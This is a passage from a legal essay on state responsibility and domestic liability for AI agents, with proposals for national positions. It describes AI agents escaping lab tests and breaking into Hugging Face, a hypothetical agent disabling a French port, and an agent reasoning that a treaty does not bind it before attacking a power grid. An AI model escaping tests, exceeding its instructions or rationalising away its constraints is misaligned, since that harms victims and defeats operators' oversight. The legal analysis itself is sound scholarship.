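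European governments could also deal with the company directly. The Commission, for example, could ask OpenAI for a report. When a Russian drone comes down in Romania, by contrast, the Romanian government can hardly summon the manufacturer, so it has to complain to Russia. A government that gets what it needs from the company has little reason to complain to the US government, and in that case its silence towards the US is not evidence of a view on international law.

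At most, one can infer that governments did not treat these intrusions as acts of the United States. Even that inference is weak, because few lawyers would have expected governments to do so, and a protest could have been made privately or gone unreported in the international press.

### What the company's home state owes

A state harmed by another country's AI company can claim that the home state failed in due diligence, the duty to take reasonable steps to stop its territory being used to harm others. This is a better argument than attributing the company's conduct to the home state. States dispute whether the duty binds them online. In 2021 the United States told a UN expert group that it had not found the practice and opinio juris to support a general obligation, so any claim against it would first have to address that objection.

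Suppose that France wins that argument after an agent being tested at a California laboratory escapes and shuts down the port of Marseille's cargo system for three days. Suppose also that no American official knew about the test.

France must first show that the operation was contrary to its rights. The rule of sovereignty binds states, but here a company did the damage. For such cases, the *Tallinn Manual* applies a test of whether the same act would have been unlawful if the host state had carried it out. It also requires serious harm. Three days without cargo at a major port might well meet that requirement, but a few thousand messages on a little-used wiki would not.

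There may be more than one host state. Researchers studying the wiki traced much of the activity to Microsoft's cloud service, which has data centres in many countries. If the agent was running on servers in Ireland, the attack came from Irish territory, but the Irish government may never have heard of the test. France would do better to direct its claim to the United States, which can regulate the company wherever its servers are, although the traditional rule is based on territory, not corporate headquarters.

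Knowledge is harder to prove. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ inferred that Albania knew about the mines in its waters because Albania watched that coast closely and nobody could have laid them unseen. France could not easily argue the same about a sealed test inside a private company. Seetharaman and Satter report that OpenAI's agents went undetected for more than a week. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity, while HSF Kramer says the company learned of it only from Hugging Face's announcement. Either way, the government had little chance of knowing before OpenAI did.

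After July 2026, however, every government would know of the general risk of such an escape, though perhaps not of the particular test. Whether that knowledge is enough depends on what the duty requires, and most of the Tallinn experts thought it does not require a state to take general precautions against future cyber operations. On that view, the United States would have to act once France told it about the attack, and would comply by making the company shut the agent down.

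Environmental law requires more of states. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, fumes from a private smelter in Canada had damaged crops and trees in the American state of Washington. The tribunal held Canada responsible and ordered controls on the smelter. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, the ICJ said that due diligence includes vigilance in enforcing rules and administrative control over private operators. A state must therefore supervise these operators before any harm crosses the border.

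An AI laboratory is more like the smelter than a gang of hackers. It is a lawful business at a known address, it repeats the risky activity, and a government can inspect it and set conditions. These similarities are a good reason to prefer the environmental version of the duty, but states that want separate practice for cyberspace, as Israel does, would not accept an analogy as proof of existing law. The United States could also point out that in *Trail Smelter*, Canada had agreed in advance to pay for proven damage.

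If the stricter version applies, a tribunal would look at what American authorities did. The International Bar Association says the Trump administration largely dismantled earlier federal AI safeguards, which the administration called barriers to innovation. California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it has now gone to court. The United States could cite California's measures, because a state may perform an international obligation through its regional authorities.

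EU law would make the comparison awkward for France. TNW points out that the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents only once they have placed the model on the market. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. If EU law does not require incident reports about such a model, it is difficult to argue that every diligent state must require them.

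### Who answers in domestic law

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of the company's inadequate safeguards.

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants keep their other arguments, including that nobody could have foreseen the harm. If the statute applies to a suit like this one, OpenAI cannot defend itself by arguing that its models chose the target, but it can still argue that it had no reason to expect them to. Utah has had a narrower rule since 2024, under which a business that breaks consumer law cannot blame generative AI.

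Other American statutes, passed in Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, deny AI legal personality. They reflect less thought about AI than they may appear to, because the same provisions also cover animals and parts of nature. They were aimed partly at campaigns for the rights of rivers, and the legislators were probably not thinking about AI agents that break into databases.

Courts have dealt more directly with who is responsible for what an AI system does. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about a refund. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay because the chatbot was just part of its website.

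The person behind an agent may escape criminal liability, because many offences require intent. HSF Kramer explains that Britain's main hacking offence requires someone to intend to obtain access and to know that it is unauthorised. A developer whose agent went beyond its instructions may have had neither. The firm thinks ordinary negligence principles could deal with civil claims more easily, though courts have not yet tested whether a company is automatically liable for a rogue agent, as an employer often is for a rogue employee.

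American lawyers quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* see much the same division. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington doubts that a prosecution would succeed without at least recklessness. Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah says the choice in civil claims is between strict liability and negligence. Hugging Face said it would not sue for now, so its case will not settle that question soon. Calo expects the next company to have a harder time arguing that it could not have foreseen an escape.

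The EU's AI Act gives agents no separate legal status. It treats them as AI systems or as products of a general-purpose model, and puts the duties on those who provide or deploy them. The law is less clear about who pays for damage. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gap the EU left when it withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. A newer directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, does count software as a product. But it compensates only individuals and covers only products on the market, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it against the maker of an unreleased prototype. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

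Governments have made the most progress towards a common text in contract law. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the UN commission on trade law, adopted a model law on automated contracting that countries can choose to enact. If a company's software orders goods, the model law attributes the order to whoever the parties agreed on or, if they made no agreement, to the person using the software for that purpose. The lack of human review is not an obstacle. Under an optional provision, the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. The agent itself never becomes a party to the contract.

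In a few official acts, by contrast, governments have named a machine as a citizen or an inventor. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, though no legal consequences are known to have followed. In 2021 South Africa granted a patent that named an AI system as the inventor, but the South African patent office does not examine applications in depth, and the patent belonged to a human applicant. Neither act made a machine legally responsible for harm.

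### From domestic liability to the law between states

These laws mostly imply that an AI agent is legally a thing, and that the person or company that makes or uses it is responsible for what it does. They differ on when that person or company is liable and on how to divide responsibility between the developer and the user.

Under this classification, the operator is responsible for the agent, so the companies would be responsible for the incidents of 2026. OpenAI would answer for the break-in at Hugging Face, and the United States would not unless it had failed in a duty of its own. The same rule would make a state responsible for an agent that one of its ministries runs, which supports the tool theory. But the domestic laws were not written for that case. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a rule about who pays a customer's refund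 does not specify when one state may take countermeasures against another.

Most of these acts also do not show opinio juris. California's legislators were deciding what defendants may argue in Californian courts, and there is no sign that they thought international law required the rule they chose. The federal government, which conducts American foreign policy, may not share California's view. The sample is also small and mostly Western. UNCITRAL's membership is much broader, but governments that adopt a model law are recommending legislation rather than declaring what already binds them.

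Lawyers could also invoke "general principles of law", which the ICJ may apply alongside treaties and custom, and which include principles common to the world's legal systems. If a survey found that nearly all of these systems hold people responsible for their machines, a court might apply that principle to relations between states. The principle would have to be minimal, since national laws differ so much on fault. It might be enough to defeat a government's argument that an agent is a separate person, but not to decide whether the government must pay for an accident it could not have foreseen.

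Domestic law may have a more practical effect by limiting what governments can credibly argue. If a ministry blamed its AI agent for a break-in abroad, the victim's lawyers would ask why the government does not accept that excuse from companies. Even if the inconsistency did not amount to estoppel, it would embarrass the government, especially if its own statutes forbid the defence.

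## Whether states should declare a position on AI agents before the next incident

A government can work out now what it thinks international law says about AI agents, or wait until an agent causes trouble between states. No government is known to have made a legal claim against another over the 2026 intrusions, so most still have that choice.

### The case for declaring early

A government that waits for an incident may have to choose a legal category within days, when it already knows which one suits it. After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, each country described the event in the legal terms that helped it. If a ministry's AI agent broke into a foreign hospital's computers, the ministry would be tempted to say that the agent had acted on its own.

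Before an incident, a government does not know whether it will be the operator or the victim, so it has reason to choose a rule it could accept in either role. Other states then have less reason to dismiss the rule as self-serving. UNIDIR's *Developing a National Position on the Interpretation of International Law*, which draws on a workshop with 19 states that had published cyber positions, reports that drafting a position makes ministries agree with one another and gives officials a framework for classifying and responding to an operation. Some participants thought publishing red lines could also deter attackers.

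Silence carries little legal risk until a government makes a legal claim, for example by telling the UN that its AI agent acted alone and that the state is not responsible. The affected states would then have a limited time to object, and those without a position would have to use part of that time to form one.

Lubin (2025) warns in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that, in the period before a war, international law is ceding authority to "silent decisions" in defence contractors' server farms and military command rooms. Even where these decisions do not count as state practice, they determine what controls an agent has. A government that has already bought thousands of agents will be reluctant to endorse a rule that those agents cannot meet.

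*Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law* (2020) observes that influence over a technology tends to decline once the technology is cheap and widely available. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies relied on them. AI agents are already in wide use, so this pattern is a stronger reason to avoid further delay than to expect early action to work.

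*Treaty-Following AI* identifies a danger that earlier machines did not pose. Suppose two states agree by treaty that their agents will not attack each other's power grids, and build the agents to obey the treaty's text. A capable agent might conclude that the treaty does not bind it because it is not a party and the law does not treat it as acting for one, much as a private company can say that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only states. It might find this argument by itself or because its operator told it to look for one. The conclusion would have no legal authority, but the agent could attack the grid before anyone corrected it. The article treats this risk as hypothetical. A more immediate risk is that a government will cite an agent's unsettled legal status after an ordinary break-in.

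### The case for waiting

A government that chooses a category early may choose one that fits later systems badly. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (Crootof, 2018) shows that the same autonomous system can be lawful if treated as a weapon and unlawful if treated as a combatant. Under the law of weapons, the test is whether soldiers can use a weapon lawfully, and they can use an autonomous one lawfully if they take enough care. Under the law on combatants, each fighter must distinguish soldiers from civilians, which Crootof thought no autonomous weapon could then do. Campaigners for a ban and their opponents both switch between the two categories when it helps them, and Crootof admits that she has done so too.

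Other comparisons did not help her much. In Just Security, she suggested that the best one might be the dogs that armies trained to carry explosives under tanks in the Second World War, but there is hardly any law about them. All these comparisons also assume a single body, whereas an autonomous system may be malware or a network of sensors. The ICRC's *New types of weapons need new forms of governance* (2018) calls existing controls "poorly adapted" to systems that cross the traditional classes of weapon. *Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI* warns that rules written for killer robots may miss the other things armies do with AI. An AI agent that now runs as one program on a ministry's account could later become a changing group of programs that hires other companies' agents. A rule about "the ministry's agent" would then be hard to apply.

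States made this kind of mistake with submarines. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 held them to the rules for surface warships, so a submarine had to get a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking the ship. But a submarine has no room for them and is vulnerable on the surface. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all sank ships without warning. *Change Without Consent* (Crootof 2016) lists the treaty among those that are hard to reconcile with later conduct that states have accepted. States did not accept this conduct immediately. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rule, but it did not base his sentence on this, because the Allies had done much the same.

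According to the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Making and Shaping LOAC Volume*, states also seldom use the procedures for ending treaty provisions, even though there is a strong case that several provisions in treaties on the law of war have lapsed or should lapse. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that making law for one technology is often a mistake, since general rules on contract, fraud or negligence can adapt to it.

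These objections count most against detailed definitions, especially in treaties. A government can accept responsibility for the agents its ministries run without deciding whether they are tools or organs of the state. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for agreeing on what to do while leaving the reasons open. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example. They were writing about divisions among AI policy scholars, but states can use the same method. A government can also revise its position later, as Estonia has done on cyber operations.

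Crootof's 2018 article calls for new law soon, to supplement the old. Relying on general law is safer within a country than between countries, because domestic courts have to decide the cases brought to them. International courts need the consent of the states involved, so a gap in international law can stay open for decades. But a formula general enough to still apply as technology changes may be too vague to settle a dispute, as the cyber consensus of 2013 shows.

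Some governments prefer to be vague because it leaves them free to act. China has at times supported some kind of ban on autonomous weapons while its armed forces keep automating. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* says the terms of that support "can be read any which way". The United States also benefited from ambiguity about satellites in the 1950s. A small state may have a more defensive reason to wait. If it declares a duty to supervise private agents and then overlooks a harmful one on its own territory, the victim will cite the declaration against it.

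Ambiguity is just as useful to states whose AI agents break into a government's own networks, so a country that is more often a target than an operator gains little from it. This argument is less persuasive for the United States and China, which have more agents and may want to keep them free to act, though they also have many networks worth attacking.

The few states that have a technology also produce most of the early practice on it. The United States, Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have authorised mining in space. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) points out that they thereby assert that mining is not the "national appropriation" that the Outer Space Treaty forbids. On military AI, ECDPM's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* predicts that the rivalry between the United States and China will shape the debate. If states rush to publish positions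 on AI agents, many might therefore copy either a detailed American paper or a Chinese paper.

But those few states will act even if the others wait, and theirs will then be the only practice. States with modest capabilities can form their own position if they work together, as the African Union did on cyber operations. UNIDIR records that Canada funded and helped to organise the training programme for African diplomats and lawyers while they developed their common position. Even so, the African rule against unauthorised access is stricter than Canada's position, which disregards negligible effects.

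### What each means can achieve

| Means | Legal effect | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| National position | Evidence of one state's view of the law | Cyber positions now cover more than 100 states, which still disagree on thresholds |
| Joint non-binding declaration | Evidence that many states share a view | The 1963 space declaration led to a treaty within four years |
| Treaty clause naming the agents it covers | Binds the parties | The Moon Agreement of 1979 failed to attract the states that launch spacecraft |
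| Marking or registration | Links an agent to a state | Flags do this for ships, but Ukraine is not known to have registered its drone boats |
| Voluntary technical code | Creates shared practice that states can later make binding | The 2026 ship code is meant to lead to binding rules in 2032 |
| Prepared protest | Stops silence from counting as acceptance | The United States protested when China took its underwater glider |

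A national position is the easiest of these to start with, because a government can issue one without anyone else's agreement. The position does not have to cover everything. The states at UNIDIR's workshop advised starting with the issues that matter most, writing clearly and including hypothetical examples. Examples would be especially useful for AI agents, because a general statement such as "States are responsible for their AI systems" does not tell a reader whether it covers an agent that an outsider has hijacked.

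A joint declaration is stronger evidence of what states accept than a declaration by one state, but diplomats may have to remove the useful details to get one. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that states could design their agents to obey a non-binding agreement as if it were binding. A government would still be legally free to depart from the agreement, but its agents would follow it until someone changed the software.

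The article proposes a treaty clause that names the agents covered, either as registered families of models or as individual registered copies. This would answer an agent's argument that the treaty does not cover it. The parties could add that the acts of any AI system under a state's jurisdiction or control count as that state's acts. But developers replace models every few months, so a list of names would need constant updating. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention as the only binding international treaty on AI. The convention defines AI systems in general terms, which should last longer than a list of names. But it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not specify when an agent's break-in is the act of a state.

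*Treaty-Following AI* discusses the work of Haataja, who expects registration to make it easier to connect a wrongful act to a particular agent, and the agent to its state. A registered agent could carry a digital credential and present it whenever it connected to an outside system. An agent sent to spy would not present one, so registration would mostly identify the agents that cause least concern. Registration could still help as flags do at sea, where a warship may board a ship that has no nationality. Network owners could similarly treat an agent without a credential as suspect and refuse it access.

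The article also raises the idea that AI companies could write a technical code themselves, but the code would become state practice only once governments adopted or applied it. Operators would also have less reason than shipowners to follow a code, because an AI agent needs no certificate to log into a foreign server.

Preparing a protest in advance is the easiest option. *The Death of Customary International Law* (Bederman 2010) describes a presumption that states had to protest "loud and often" to avoid being bound by an emerging custom. The conditions Azaria draws from the cases are less strict, but a cautious state can act as if the presumption were true. Its lawyers could now draft a note rejecting any claim that a machine's autonomy relieves its operator of responsibility, and settle who may send it. Such a note would do little to develop a rule, however.

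### Hidden acts, private operators and many copies

An AI agent may leave only log entries that a human hacker could also have produced. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, how quickly other states notice a violation depends on what the treaty covers. If agents are supposed to transfer money or technology, the recipient will soon notice that nothing has arrived. If agents must not attack certain infrastructure, the victim can see the attack but may not know whether an agent carried it out or whose agent it was. If a treaty forbids a state from using agents for AI research on its internal networks, a violation may stay hidden for a long time. A legal position that depends on how autonomous the attacker was would be very hard for other states to apply. Holding the operator responsible regardless of autonomy avoids that problem, although the victim still has to find the operator.

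Companies run most agents, and a position limited to state-run agents would not have covered any of the test break-ins of 2026. Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* notes that international law does not directly bind companies, but that governments must prevent cross-border harm both when they use agents and when they regulate them. States could promise in a treaty to pass laws on private agents. *Treaty-Following AI* also suggests a stricter clause that would make a state responsible for violations by any agent operating from its territory. Such a clause goes well beyond present law, and countries that host many data centres would have good reason to refuse it.

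A ship has one flag and is in one place, but copies of an agent can run in many countries at once. A French firm, for example, may use an American model on servers in Ireland and Singapore. France can regulate the user, the United States can regulate the developer, and Ireland and Singapore can regulate the servers. Space law has dealt with a similar overlap. Under the 1972 liability convention, a "launching state" is any state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. States that launch an object jointly are each liable for all of the damage. Governments could make a similar rule for AI agents, so that a victim would not have to work out which state had the closest connection. No existing rule does this, so states would have to agree on a new one.

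### Could an agent's own acts count as state practice?

*Treaty-Following AI* speculates that if the law attributed AI agents' acts to states, those acts might also count as state practice and make treaty interpretation more stable. Suppose a coastguard's AI agent grants ten thousand requests from foreign crewless ships to enter the state's waters. The permits are the state's acts because the coastguard is an organ of the state. But copies of one program following one instruction are applying a single policy, so the number of permits adds little to the evidence for that policy.

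The permits are also weak evidence of opinio juris. The agent's written reasons are not the government's view of the law unless officials adopt them, for example by publishing the instruction or defending a permit when another state objects. If the government disowns the agent's decisions, a court should consider that too.

Treaty interpretation by AI agents could also become circular. An agent that interprets a treaty properly has to consider what the parties have done under it. If that record includes earlier decisions by agents, one agent's mistake becomes evidence for the next. Interpretation would then be more stable, but it might settle on an error that no government had chosen.

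### Labels as legal moves

The wording of a declaration can change what obligations states think they have. *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles* (Kgomosotho, 2025) compares the new vocabulary of military AI with terms that states introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001, such as the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. States use that doctrine to justify force against armed groups in countries that have not stopped them, but still disagree about whether it is lawful.

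Kgomosotho's main example from AI is the phrase "bias mitigation". Human rights law requires states to eliminate discrimination, but a state that promises to mitigate bias promises only to reduce it. A policy paper cannot relax a treaty by itself, and engineers also use "bias" for errors that have nothing to do with discrimination. But if governments described their legal duty as bias mitigation for years, others could cite this as state practice when interpreting the treaty.

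Kgomosotho objects to "responsible AI" for a different reason, fearing that some governments will find the term politically charged, which would make consensus harder. The term can also mislead, because a state that promises to use AI responsibly is promising to take care, not accepting responsibility for whatever the AI does.

Governments should be equally careful with the words they use for AI agents. A victim's government that calls a neighbour's agent "rogue" in its first press release makes it easier for the neighbour to deny responsibility, because the word suggests that nobody was in charge. "Malfunction" suggests a machine that somebody was operating. Kgomosotho's model for handling new terms is the debate over "meaningful human control" of weapons, in which governments examined the phrase for years and some openly rejected it.

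### Questions for a national position

A useful position on AI agents could be a few pages long and could admit where the government has not made up its mind. It would answer these questions:

1. Is the state responsible when an agent that one of its ministries runs disobeys its instructions? The government should say whether its answer changes if an outsider has taken control of the agent.
2. What must the state do about agents that companies run? Its duty might begin only when someone warns it about a particular agent, or it might have to supervise developers beforehand.
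3. Which rules can a state break through an agent when no person intended the harm? The answer may be different for sovereignty, intervention and the use of force.
4. If the developer, the servers and the user are in different countries, which government should the victim approach, and can more than one be liable?
5. What will the government do when it learns of an incident? If its own agent caused the harm, it could promise to stop the agent, keep the logs and tell the other state. If it is the victim, it should say what it would need to know before calling the intrusion an armed attack.
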